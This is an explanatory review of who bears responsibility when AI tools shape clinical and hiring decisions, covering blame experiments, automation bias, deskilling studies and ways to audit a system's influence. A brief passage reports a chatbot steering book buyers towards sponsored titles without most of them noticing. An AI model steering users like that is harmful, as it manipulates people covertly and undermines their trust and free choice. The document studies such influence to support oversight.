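The AMA has proposed that accountability should lie with whichever party is best placed to understand an AI tool's risks and prevent or reduce harm, according to Tanner (2026) in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) had already argued in *Artificial intelligence in health care* that developers should share accountability, because clinicians have less control over an AI system's decisions and know less about how it reaches them.

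Organisations often don't settle these matters in advance. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases where nobody has clearly been assigned to validate, monitor and correct a clinical AI system, or where nobody does this work. Agyei proposes a framework that names who is responsible at each stage of a system's life, including who investigates incidents, and sets out how patients obtain redress. The framework is a proposal for good governance, not a description of existing law.

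The Epic Sepsis Model, one of the cases Agyei examines, shows why the person making the final choice can't do all of this work. Hundreds of American hospitals used the model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in a later test on 38,455 hospital stays, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. In 1,000 such stays, about 66 patients would have sepsis. The model would flag about 181 patients, of whom 22 would have sepsis, and miss the other 44 cases.

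A doctor sees one alert at a time and can't work out these rates from a few patients. The developer could have published better evidence. Each hospital could have compared the alerts with its own records, which matters because a model can do well on the developer's data and badly on a particular hospital's patients. *From Integrated Care to Learning Systems* notes that the model performed substantially worse than its developer had claimed, and that staff soon ignore an alert that sounds too often.

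Hiring errors are even harder to find because an employer gets no feedback on the people it rejects. It would have to look for errors, for example by interviewing a random sample of the people the filter removed. Under the AMA's rule, the main duties in the hiring example could be divided as follows.

| Duty | Designer | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Explain what the score predicts and what it leaves out | Decide whether the score suits the job, and tell managers how it works |
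| Validation | Test for errors before sale and after updates, including errors about groups such as people with career breaks | Test the system on its own applicants, including some whom the filter removed |
| Time to review | Present applications so that managers can check them quickly | Give managers enough time to check them |
| Authority to refuse | Build in a way to see all applicants and request another list | Let managers refuse without harming their careers |

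Some of these duties depend on one another. A "show all" button achieves little if a manager has four hours for twenty vacancies with eight applicants each, which leaves 90 seconds per application. Only the employer can change that. If the designer left the button out, the employer can't add it, but can ask for it or buy another system. A designer that advertises the product as a way to avoid reading applications can't meet its duties by putting a warning in the manual.

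Contracts can obscure this division. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the AMA's framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which commit one party to covering another's losses. Such a clause can determine who pays, subject to liability law, but it doesn't change who knew about a flaw or could have fixed it.

The employer also needs a way to correct mistakes. Rubel and colleagues describe how Houston's school district used a company's secret formula to identify ineffective teachers, and in the first three years removed 20% to 25% of those with poor ratings. The district told teachers that to correct one person's score, it would have to pay to rerun the analysis for everybody, which might change their colleagues' scores. An employer that can't afford to correct a score shouldn't dismiss or reject people because of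 it.

Somebody must also give the people affected an explanation. Loi and Spielkamp point out that a rejected candidate may be entitled to an explanation from the employee who used the software, but not from that employee's boss or the developer. In the hiring case, the head of personnel should have to explain why managers see two names, and the designer should have to explain why a career break lowers the score.

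### Could the AI system itself be responsible?

On most accounts, an AI system can't itself be responsible. Loi and Spielkamp studied 16 guidelines on AI in public administration and found that such guidelines are normally written on the assumption that only people can be accountable. One reason is that a responsible party must be able to explain its own intentions and reasons. Blame is also part of a relationship between people who can make demands on each other. Rubel and colleagues say we might be impressed by an autopilot that steers a ship to safety, but it would make no sense to admire or resent it as we would a captain. Engineers can repair a faulty system by retraining it, but that doesn't punish it.

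Tigard disagrees, arguing that some of our practices of holding others responsible can extend to AI systems. Mills and Sætra reject arguments that machines may become complex and autonomous enough to be accountable. Loi and Spielkamp deny accountability to AI only as long as it lacks the features needed for human-level agency.

Even if an AI system could bear some responsibility, the designer and the employer would not necessarily bear less. An employer that appoints a biased recruiter is responsible for the appointment and for failing to supervise the recruiter, even though the recruiter is responsible too. The applicant with the career break would still need a person with the power to reopen the decision.

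## Whom do people blame, and do the choosers feel responsible?

Arguments about who deserves blame don't show whether the manager will feel responsible, or whom the rejected applicant will blame. Psychologists, economists and legal scholars have studied both questions in experiments. Their results seem to conflict at first. In some experiments, people who work with an AI system feel less responsible, and in others, people put more of the responsibility on the human.

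### Choosers with fewer options

*Don't blame me* reports an experiment in which 274 online participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second flight videos. Thirty seconds into each video, a sound signalled a problem, such as a low battery or strong wind. When the video ended, the participant had up to seven seconds to choose an action, such as landing or flying higher, or to reject every action.

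The screen always listed six actions. One group could choose any of them. For the other three groups, a simulated AI system greyed out some actions, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine flights the correct action was always available, so participants with a single action only had to click it. In the tenth flight every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one crash. They then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

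Participants with only one available action felt much less responsible than those in the other three groups. They also thought they had done less to cause the crash and understood it less well. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly.

Accuracy also changed only when one action was left. Participants with one action chose correctly more often and faster than the rest, but those with two did no better than those with six. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the same participants, reports that the wrong actions left available were the ones people had picked most often in an earlier study. Cutting six actions to two therefore mostly removed mistakes that few people would have made, which may explain why accuracy did not improve.

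Felt responsibility changed at the same point as accuracy, so it is hard to tell why it changed. Participants with several actions had probably crashed the drone through their own mistakes in some of the first nine flights, while those with one action rarely had. Some may have felt responsible because they remembered those mistakes rather than because they had a choice in the last flight.

The paper is inconsistent about how participants judged the AI system. Its abstract says that judgements of the system and its developer did not change between conditions. The results confirm this for the developer, but participants with one action and those with six differed significantly in how responsible they rated the system.

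Participants could always refuse to act, but they did so in only about 2% of decisions, and in 3% when they had a single action. *Don't blame me* treats refusal as a pseudo-choice, since doing nothing could not save the drone. Faas and colleagues also report that participants with one action felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful, and that these effects grew during the session. An employer that reduces a manager's job to one button might therefore make the manager less motivated over time. It might get fewer errors at first, but only if the system is usually right, as this one was in nine flights out of ten.

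Feeling responsible may not be enough to make people step in. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of self-driving cars in which people generally accepted responsibility for operating the car. But those who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware of their surroundings, and people's sense of agency did not significantly influence whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong.

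### An AI system as partner or adviser

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which participants read about a bank employee who processed loan applications with either an AI system or a human colleague. In some versions, the participant was cast as the employee. An internal investigation had found the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but nothing in the story indicated which partner had made it. Participants then divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers assigned more of it to the employee.

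| Study and mistake | Participants | Whom they judged | With an AI partner | With a human partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discrimination | 302 | Themselves | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2: falsified financial information | 602 in both versions | Another employee | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2: filing error | | Another employee | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3: loans too large to repay | 296 | Themselves | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
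| 4: discrimination | 601 in both versions | Another employee | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4: discrimination | | Themselves | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

In every comparison, participants assigned the employee a larger share of the responsibility when the partner was an AI, by about 7 to 14 points. (The paper gives two figures for the falsification case, 64.6 and 65.6, so that difference is either 13 or 14 points.) The standardised differences ranged from *d* = 0.24 to 0.71. The effect also appeared when participants imagined being the employee, even though people usually try to deflect blame from themselves.

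Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy. People see an AI system as working within limits that humans set, so the employee seems like the one who could have acted differently. In the second study, participants rated the employee's autonomy relative to their partner's at about 70 out of 100 when the partner was an AI system and about 53 when it was a colleague. In a statistical analysis, perceived autonomy accounted for 5.3 points of the average 12.2-point effect. The researchers tested two other explanations, that AI threatens people's sense of their own worth and that people think it has less of a mind, but neither accounted for the effect.

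The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the researchers measured perceived autonomy but did not vary it. Participants judged imagined cases, all set in a bank. The researchers also did not preregister the studies by publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, which would have made it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Four studies with the same result make a chance finding unlikely, but they all used a similar scale with room for only two parties. Participants who thought that software can't be responsible, and who would have preferred to blame the bank or the software company, could only move the slider towards the employee. The studies therefore don't show that people would blame a hiring manager more than the employer.

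Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, used real money and preregistered their main hypotheses. They first had 60 people choose between keeping all 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity. Before choosing, some read advice to be selfish or generous, written by either a person or GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The others read no advice.

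A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged every combination of advice and choice. For each one, they could spend up to 20 of their own 70 points on punishment, and each point they spent took three from the person who had made the choice. The researchers paid a randomly selected tenth of the participants according to these decisions.

| Advice before a selfish choice | Points spent on punishment, human adviser | Points spent on punishment, AI adviser |
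|---|---|---|
| To be selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| To be generous | 6.21 | 6.03 |

Participants spent an average of 5.41 points punishing a selfish choice when the chooser had received no advice. Selfish advice partly excused the choice, reducing punishment by about a fifth, while ignoring generous advice increased it by 13%. Punishment did not differ significantly between advice from a person and advice from GPT-4. After selfish advice, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two sources stayed within about a third of a point of zero.

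When Leib and colleagues asked the same participants to divide responsibility between the adviser and the person who followed selfish advice, they assigned the follower 64% when the adviser was an AI and 62% when it was human. The difference is in the same direction as in the bank studies, but it is much smaller and comes from an exploratory analysis. Leib and colleagues suggest that the adviser mattered more for responsibility than for punishment because the responsibility question mentioned both parties, whereas participants could punish only one. Participants didn't see the wording of the advice, so the experiment can't show whether people would blame someone less for following an especially persuasive chatbot.

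### Handing an unfair choice to someone else

In the hiring example, the employer sets up the list and leaves the final choice to the manager. Economists have used games without AI to test whether passing on a decision also passes on the blame.

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) had groups of four share 20 points. Player A could choose a fair split, with 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave 9 points each to A and B and 1 point each to two receivers. In some versions, A could also let B choose. One of the receivers could then pay 1 point to take up to 7 points from the other players.

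| How the unfair split came about | Average points taken from A | Average points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A delegated and B chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A left the choice to a computerised die | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| A could only be fair or delegate, and B chose it | 1.53 | 2.85 |

By delegating, A avoided about 70% of the punishment. The share of A players who delegated rose from 17% when receivers couldn't punish anyone to 56% when they could, and in that case delegating was on average the most profitable choice. In a ten-round version, receivers continued to punish mainly B, even after they had seen how the game worked. Leaving the choice to a die protected A less than delegating to B did. It isn't clear whether people would treat an AI system more like B or more like the die.

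Bartling and Fischbacher explain the punishments by how much each player raised the probability of the unfair split. Calculated from the players' actual choices, for example, that probability was 39% before anyone moved, 40% once A had delegated, and 100% once B had chosen the unfair split. B therefore accounts for 98% of the increase (60 of 61 percentage points) and A for 2%. The measure correctly predicts that B gets most of the punishment, but receivers directed about a quarter of it at A.

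The measure also implies that people shouldn't blame someone who had no way of being fair. Oexl, in thesis research with Grossman, tested this with 236 participants. Player A could split $20 equally or choose one of two unfair splits, each giving $9 to A and $9 to an intermediary. The unfair splits differed only in which receiver got the remaining $2. A could also delegate the choice to the intermediary, who could choose only between the two unfair splits. The intermediary was like a manager who can choose between two applicants but not the better one the system left out.

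Receivers took an average of $2.58 from A when A chose an unfair split directly, and $1.92 when A delegated the choice. The amount they took from the intermediary rose from $0.95 to $1.72 with delegation. The intermediary then bore almost half of the two players' combined punishment, even though only A could have prevented the unfair split. In another version, the intermediary only pressed a button that made the computer pick one of the unfair splits at random. The intermediary's punishment hardly rose in that version, from $1.06 to $1.20, although it had only 32 receivers, compared with 81 in the first. Intermediaries also underestimated how much of the blame would shift to them.

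Taking money from another player doesn't necessarily show blame. Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, points out that participants may not think an unequal split is wrong. Hill therefore asked people directly how much they blamed a legislature and a government agency in stories about unpopular policies. They blamed the legislature significantly less when it delegated to a powerless agency than when it acted directly. This supports the conclusion from the games.

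Using a go-between can backfire, however. Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?* compared decision-makers who announced an unfair split themselves with those who used a spokesperson. Receivers punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily when the spokesperson delivered the news. The researchers attribute this to how the spokespersons delivered it. An employer may therefore gain less from having a manager announce a rejection than from having the manager appear to choose.

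### Doctors who accept or reject AI advice

Doctors may expect to take the blame if AI advice turns out to be wrong. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* said "it's still going to be the doctor". Experiments with mock jurors suggest that following AI advice can still help a doctor's defence.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked American adults to judge a doctor who treated a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high. In each version, the doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

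In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German participants, including doctors because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts instead of lay juries. The table shows the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Dose given | AI advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
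|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Other dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Same dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Other dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In all four samples, the doctor who gave a nonstandard dose against the system's advice got the lowest rating. American adults in 2023 rated doctors 0.42 points higher when the system had recommended the dose they gave, whichever dose it was, and 0.29 points higher when they gave the standard dose. Both effects were larger in 2020, at 1.22 and 0.68 points. When the system had recommended the dose, the German doctors rated nonstandard and standard doses about equally.

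When the system recommended the nonstandard dose, people in the newer samples rated accepting and rejecting the advice about equally. A doctor who overrides unusual advice and gives standard care therefore doesn't seem to gain any protection. But they were rating short written cases, while real jurors would hear expert witnesses and discuss the case. The sample of German doctors was also small (248 people).

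### Why the results seem to conflict

In the drone experiment, people with no alternative felt less responsible than people with several. The bank studies changed only the employee's partner and gave no details about the employee's options. A manager who can approve only one name might therefore feel less responsible than one with a real choice, yet colleagues might still hold that manager more responsible than if a human assistant had prepared the list.

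Who is judging also matters. In the fourth bank study, participants assigned 8 to 10 points less to themselves than to another employee in the same position. This gap was about as large as the effect of the AI partner, which was similar whether participants judged themselves or the other employee. No outsiders judged the participants in the drone experiment, so it can't show whether onlookers would have excused those with a single action.

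Whether the person had a real alternative may explain more of the difference. The people who received selfish advice could still choose the generous option, and the doctors could choose either dose, so the final decision was clearly theirs. The bank stories didn't specify whether the employee could overrule the AI system, and participants may have assumed the employee could. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest testing whether the effect reverses when procedures in the story limit what the human can do.

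Having two options rather than one or none increased how responsible people felt in the drone experiment and how much they were punished in Oexl's game. Drone overseers felt as responsible with two actions as with six. In Oexl's game, receivers punished the intermediary more for picking one of two unfair splits, but not significantly more for starting a random draw. A hiring page with one name and an "approve" button might therefore leave the manager feeling less responsible, while a second name could restore the feeling and attract blame from others. This is less certain if the second applicant is plainly unsuitable, since many people found the second action in the drone experiment plausible.

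### Why blame doesn't settle what people deserve

No available action could have prevented the crash in the drone's last flight, yet participants who had six actions to choose from felt more responsible than those who had one. Their feeling may have been reasonable if it was about earlier mistakes, but it isn't evidence that they deserved blame for the last crash.

How much people blame someone can also depend on luck. In Bartling and Fischbacher's game, receivers took 1.31 points from an A player who delegated the choice to B if B chose the unfair split, but only 0.24 if B chose the fair one. When A delegated to a die instead, the figures were 2.98 and 0.56. The A players had done the same thing in each pair of cases. Philosophers such as Zimmerman, who hold that consequences don't add to blame, would say they deserved equal blame.

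In the bank studies, participants put more responsibility on the human, although they had no evidence that the human had made the mistake. An employee who takes the blame for an AI partner's error is in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, even if the employee agrees with the verdict. To judge how much blame the employee deserves, we would need to know what they could have noticed and whether they had the authority to stop the loan.

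The mock jurors may have had a better reason for their ratings. If a reliable system recommends a dose, that is some evidence that a careful doctor could choose it. But a doctor who checks the advice deserves a different judgement from one who accepts it without thinking, and the experiments didn't compare the two.

Whether someone deserves blame is also a different question from whether blaming them is justified all things considered, a distinction drawn in the philosophy paper *Situational dependence and blames arrow* (2024). A hospital might decide not to blame a doctor who was at fault because it wants staff to report errors. An employer might discipline a manager as a warning to others, even though the manager could not have found the missing applicant.

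## Why is the AI system's influence hard to audit when the user relies on its expertise?

A manager who takes the blame for a bad appointment may want to prove that the AI system steered the choice, and an employer may want to check for steering before anything goes wrong. Both face the same difficulty:

1. To judge whether the page listed the right two applicants, the manager has to know who the other six were and how much each criterion should count.
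2. The employer bought the system because managers lack that knowledge or have no time to acquire it.
3. The manager can therefore check the list only by doing the work that the system was supposed to do.

This problem is more serious when the user lacks expertise than when they only lack time. A manager who judges applicants well but is short of time can read all eight applications for one in every ten vacancies and learn a good deal about how the system handles the other vacancies. But a doctor who can't see the pattern that an image system responds to gains little from looking at more images. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer more to a system's output when it is harder to verify independently. They may therefore check the output least when errors are hardest to spot.

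The manager could ask the system why it dropped the other six. Suppose the answer is that they lacked continuous experience. The manager then has to work out whether this actually lowered their scores and whether it should have, which is no easier than checking the list.

Explanations have also done little to protect doctors from bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the harm. The paper also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations that contained errors still made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis.

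Users can also approve a recommendation without accepting the reasons for it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people compared three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. One recommended the option that the participant's values favoured, but for other reasons. Another argued from the participant's values to the opposite conclusion, and a third matched the participant on both. Participants most often said they would consult the adviser that shared their values but reached the opposite conclusion (40% of selections). People can evidently separate a recommendation from its reasons, but an approval records only that the user agreed with the recommendation.

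The influence is also hard to audit because users seldom notice when a system is steering them, logs omit the rejected options, the designer and the employer each hold part of the evidence, and relying on a system may weaken the skills needed to check it.

### What users notice and what logs keep

When a chatbot steered book buyers towards sponsored titles, most of them reported no bias, so an employer can't count on managers' complaints to reveal it. An ordinary log may not reveal it either, because it might record that the manager approved the first applicant at 10.42, but not which six names the system removed, how it described the other two or where it put the tick.

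Sometimes the log doesn't capture the influence at all. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) studied people who had agreed to share their web browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Among people who had shown no recent interest in a brand, 7.2% searched Google for it in the week after a chatbot recommended it, compared with 2.9% in similar periods before the recommendation. The share who visited the brand's website rose from 3.1% to 5.5%. The website's log would typically list the search engine as the source of such a visit, because it has no record of the chatbot's recommendation.

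The study was not randomised, and some people may have been about to look for the brand anyway. However, searches for similar brands that the chatbot hadn't named rose by only 0.6 points, which makes this less likely to explain most of the effect. Both authors work for Scrunch AI, which runs the measurement system, and they did not publish the number of users.

Even a detailed log doesn't record what people thought. *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* points out that tutoring software records each request for a hint, but not whether the learner felt free to refuse help or would rather have asked a teacher. Similarly, a hiring log can't show that a manager wanted to see more applicants but didn't dare to ask.

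### Evidence in two places

In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) examined an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was considering adopting. They interviewed recruiters, hiring managers, technical staff and the tool's supplier, and drew the process as a network showing what information each step uses and produces. The tool interviews applicants by chat, scores each answer and gives the recruiter a ranked list.

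Software scored most applicants, but the supplier sent a minority to human scorers. The municipality could not tell from the output which applicants these were. The human scorers took an applicant's earlier answers into account, whereas the software scored each answer separately. Two identical totals could therefore mean different things, and a recruiter would have no reason to suspect it.

Brännström and colleagues imagine a rejected applicant who appeals. The official handling the appeal sees two hostile answers that scored zero, followed by sixteen competent answers that all scored low. The low scores look wrong, but the official can't find out whether a person or the software gave them, or how. The supplier has that information, but it can't tell from its scoring tests how much a low score harms an applicant, because that depends on what the municipality does with the list.

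### Does relying on a system weaken the ability to check it?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output without checking it enough. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, they changed their minds about whether the percentage was above or below 25%, each time to agree with the system. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

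The study reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560 cases). But those 560 include cases in which the advice was correct, so the experts must have followed wrong advice at a higher rate when they received it. Time pressure didn't make them follow wrong advice more often, but it appeared to make their errors larger.

Other studies found larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues in which even very experienced readers were right 82.3% of the time when the AI suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below the level people reached without advice. Training may help. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*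 found, in a simulation with 20 radiology residents, that the odds of automation bias were about 91% lower at the higher of two training levels. With so few residents, the true benefit could be much smaller.

People may also lose the ability to do the task without the system. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 doctors at four Polish clinics who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The clinics introduced AI that marks suspected polyps on the screen, and used it on some dates but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI before and after the introduction. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall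 of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so seasonal changes or differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination didn't change.

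These doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, so three months seems too short for them to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have looked less carefully. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) quotes the researchers' suggestion that continuous exposure to AI can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it.

A later trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used the AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate was 31.9% before, 39.5% during and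 36.3% after. The difference between their before and after rates was not significant once the researchers adjusted for which doctor performed each examination.

This doesn't rule out some loss of skill, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%. The trials also differed in design. The Norwegian doctors stopped using the AI altogether, while the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without it. It is therefore unsettled whether AI makes experienced endoscopists worse.

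Newcomers who rely on an AI system may never learn to check its work. Lenharo reports a trial in which the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the assisted group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The assisted group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check code written by an AI system.

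### Logging the full option set

A fuller log would keep all eight applications and their scores, the two names shown and their descriptions, the position of the tick, and the version of the software. It would also record which applications the manager opened. An auditor could then see that the system removed every applicant with a career break. The entropy measure can't detect this if the system does it for every vacancy.

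The log wouldn't show whether removing these applicants was a mistake, or whether the tick influenced anybody. It would also leave out people who never applied, perhaps because the advertisement didn't reach them.

Decisions without AI can leave even poorer records. In the municipality, recruiters and hiring managers chose the shortlist in a meeting that left only rough scores and personal notes. Brännström and colleagues concluded that the personnel manager couldn't reconstruct from the records how the municipality had reached a decision. The manager could partly do so if an AI ranking replaced the first round of human scoring. After the assessment, the municipality began to log its informal decisions, and the supplier had to disclose which applicants the human scorers had assessed.

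### Randomising the default

An employer can measure the influence of the tick by assigning it at random. Suppose the employer selects 400 vacancies in which the two listed applicants have almost equal scores, and randomly labels one applicant A and the other B. A computer then ticks A in half the vacancies and B in the other half.

| Position of the tick | Manager chose A | Manager chose B |
|---|---|---|
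| Beside A (200 vacancies) | 130 (65%) | 70 (35%) |
| Beside B (200 vacancies) | 90 (45%) | 110 (55%) |

Moving the tick changes the share choosing A by 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 10 to 30). Random placement of the tick should make the two groups of vacancies otherwise similar, so the employer can conclude that the tick affects decisions.

Suppose the page ticked A, the manager chose A, and B complains that they lost the job because of the tick. If no manager ever rejects a candidate because of a tick, about 90 of the 130 managers who chose A would have done so anyway, and the other 40 chose A because of the tick. The chance that B lost the job because of the tick is therefore 40 out of 130, or about 31%. The data don't show which 40 managers these were.

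The chance could also be much higher, because some managers may distrust the tick and choose the other name, which hides part of the tick's effect on everybody else. For example, the same table would result if, in each group of 200, 110 managers followed the tick, 70 did the opposite and 20 always chose A. The tick would then have decided 110 of the 130 choices of A, or 85%. It's unlikely that so many managers would go against the tick, but the table can't rule it out. To settle B's complaint, the employer would need to know what the same manager would have done with the tick beside B, and nobody can observe that.

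Randomising the order of the names has the same limitation. Neither test measures the filter's effect, because A and B both got through it. The result may also apply only to close contests, since a tick should matter less when one applicant is clearly better. But without randomisation, even the average effect is uncertain. Iannelli and Ai accept that some users may have become interested in a particular brand during the conversation, and that only a randomised design could rule out this explanation.

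### Asking other experts or another system

An employer could take a random sample of vacancies and ask experienced recruiters to read all eight applications for each one without seeing the system's scores. The recruiters have the knowledge that the manager lacks, so comparing their shortlists with the system's can reveal strong applicants whom the system removed.

A disagreement between the experts and the system doesn't show which is right, though. *AI Consilium* cites a trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians using GPT-4 did not outperform GPT-4 alone. If a system is better than the experts at a task, many of the disagreements will come from the experts' mistakes. The experts may also share the system's faults. For example, recruiters who have always avoided applicants with career breaks will approve of a system that learned from their decisions.

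Managers can do a simpler version of this check by writing down their own choice before they see the recommendation, as the pathologists did. They can still benefit from the advice. *AI Consilium* also cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. But managers can only do this check with the applicants they are shown.

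Running the applications through a second system is cheaper and can cover every vacancy. Suppose each system wrongly drops the best applicant in 10% of vacancies. If their errors are independent, both drop the best applicant in only 1% of vacancies. If both learned from similar hiring records and make identical errors, that figure is 10%, and comparing the systems reveals none of these errors. Agreement between two systems is therefore weak evidence unless the auditor knows that their errors are different. When the systems disagree, the manager still has to decide which one is right.

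It can be more useful to rerun the original system with one detail changed. If deleting the career break moves an applicant from sixth place to first, the break kept them off the list. This test can explain a single decision, which the randomised tick can't do, but it doesn't show whether the manager would then have hired that applicant. It also requires access to the working software, and the tool that Brännström and colleagues examined offered the municipality no function for running such tests.

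### Finding the applicants whom nobody saw

Brännström and colleagues also compared three ways in which the municipality could use the tool.

| Use of the tool | How applicants reach the interview stage | Can the hiring manager tell whether they can take responsibility for the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| To check mandatory requirements | Recruiters and the hiring manager score everyone who meets the requirements, then agree on a shortlist | Yes |
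| To replace the first round of human scoring | Recruiters and the hiring manager agree on a shortlist, starting from the AI ranking | Partly |
| To select the top-ranked applicants | The AI ranking decides | Not for the applicants it excludes |

The software is identical in all three cases, so testing it alone would give the same result for each. But in the third case, a group of applicants goes "unseen by any human assessor", so the interviewers can't reconsider them, even if they use careful judgement. Even in the first case, the software rejects people who fail a mandatory requirement, so a badly chosen requirement could exclude good applicants without anyone reading their applications.

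An auditor can find such groups from the design of a process, before the employer uses it on applicants. The municipality had not yet introduced the tool when the researchers mapped it. However, the map doesn't show whether the excluded applicants were good candidates, and it is only as accurate as the descriptions it is based on. Brännström and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who lets friends through more easily, which a map of the official process wouldn't show. Brännström co-owns the firm that the municipality paid for the assessment, though the firm received no payment for the academic analysis.

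### The Agency Allocation Framework

*Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* offers a procedure for planning an audit, which it calls the Agency Allocation Framework. An investigator using it answers five questions, preferably before collecting or analysing any data:

1. Which decision is at issue?
2. Who can make, veto or override it?
3. How does the system structure the options?
4. What counts as evidence, what remains unobserved, and who is accountable for errors?
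5. Over what period should one judge the consequences?

The framework is for education, but its questions also apply to the hiring page. If the decision at issue is who gets considered, rather than which of two candidates gets the job, the audit has to include the filter. The period matters because managers who read every application in the first week may no longer do so a year later.

The fourth question also requires the investigator to consider rival explanations. In the tutoring example, a student who asks for many hints may be gaming the system, getting useful support or responding to software that pushes hints too hard. If managers approve 95% of the ticked names, the recommendations may be excellent or the managers may have stopped reading. The framework doesn't identify which explanation is right or provide a measure of influence, and its designers acknowledge that it still needs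 validation.

### Testing whether human oversight works

The European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, including those used in hiring, and that their assigned overseers can remain aware of automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways to test compliance.

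An auditor with a checklist could ask whether managers have received training, whether anyone has told them about automation bias and whether the system has a stop button. This is cheap, but an employer could pass even if its managers approve every list without reading it. The auditor could instead observe people overseeing the system and measure how often they notice and correct bad outputs. This tests whether the measures on the checklist work, but it needs specialists in human behaviour research, which small companies may not be able to afford. The results may not apply to another workplace, and it is unclear how often to repeat the test after software updates or staff changes.

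Both approaches also need a standard of success. Langer and colleagues point out that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, and that it is hard to measure whether somebody understands a system's limitations. Without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass, especially if an auditor accepts justifications the employer thought of afterwards. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for example by running an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear result.

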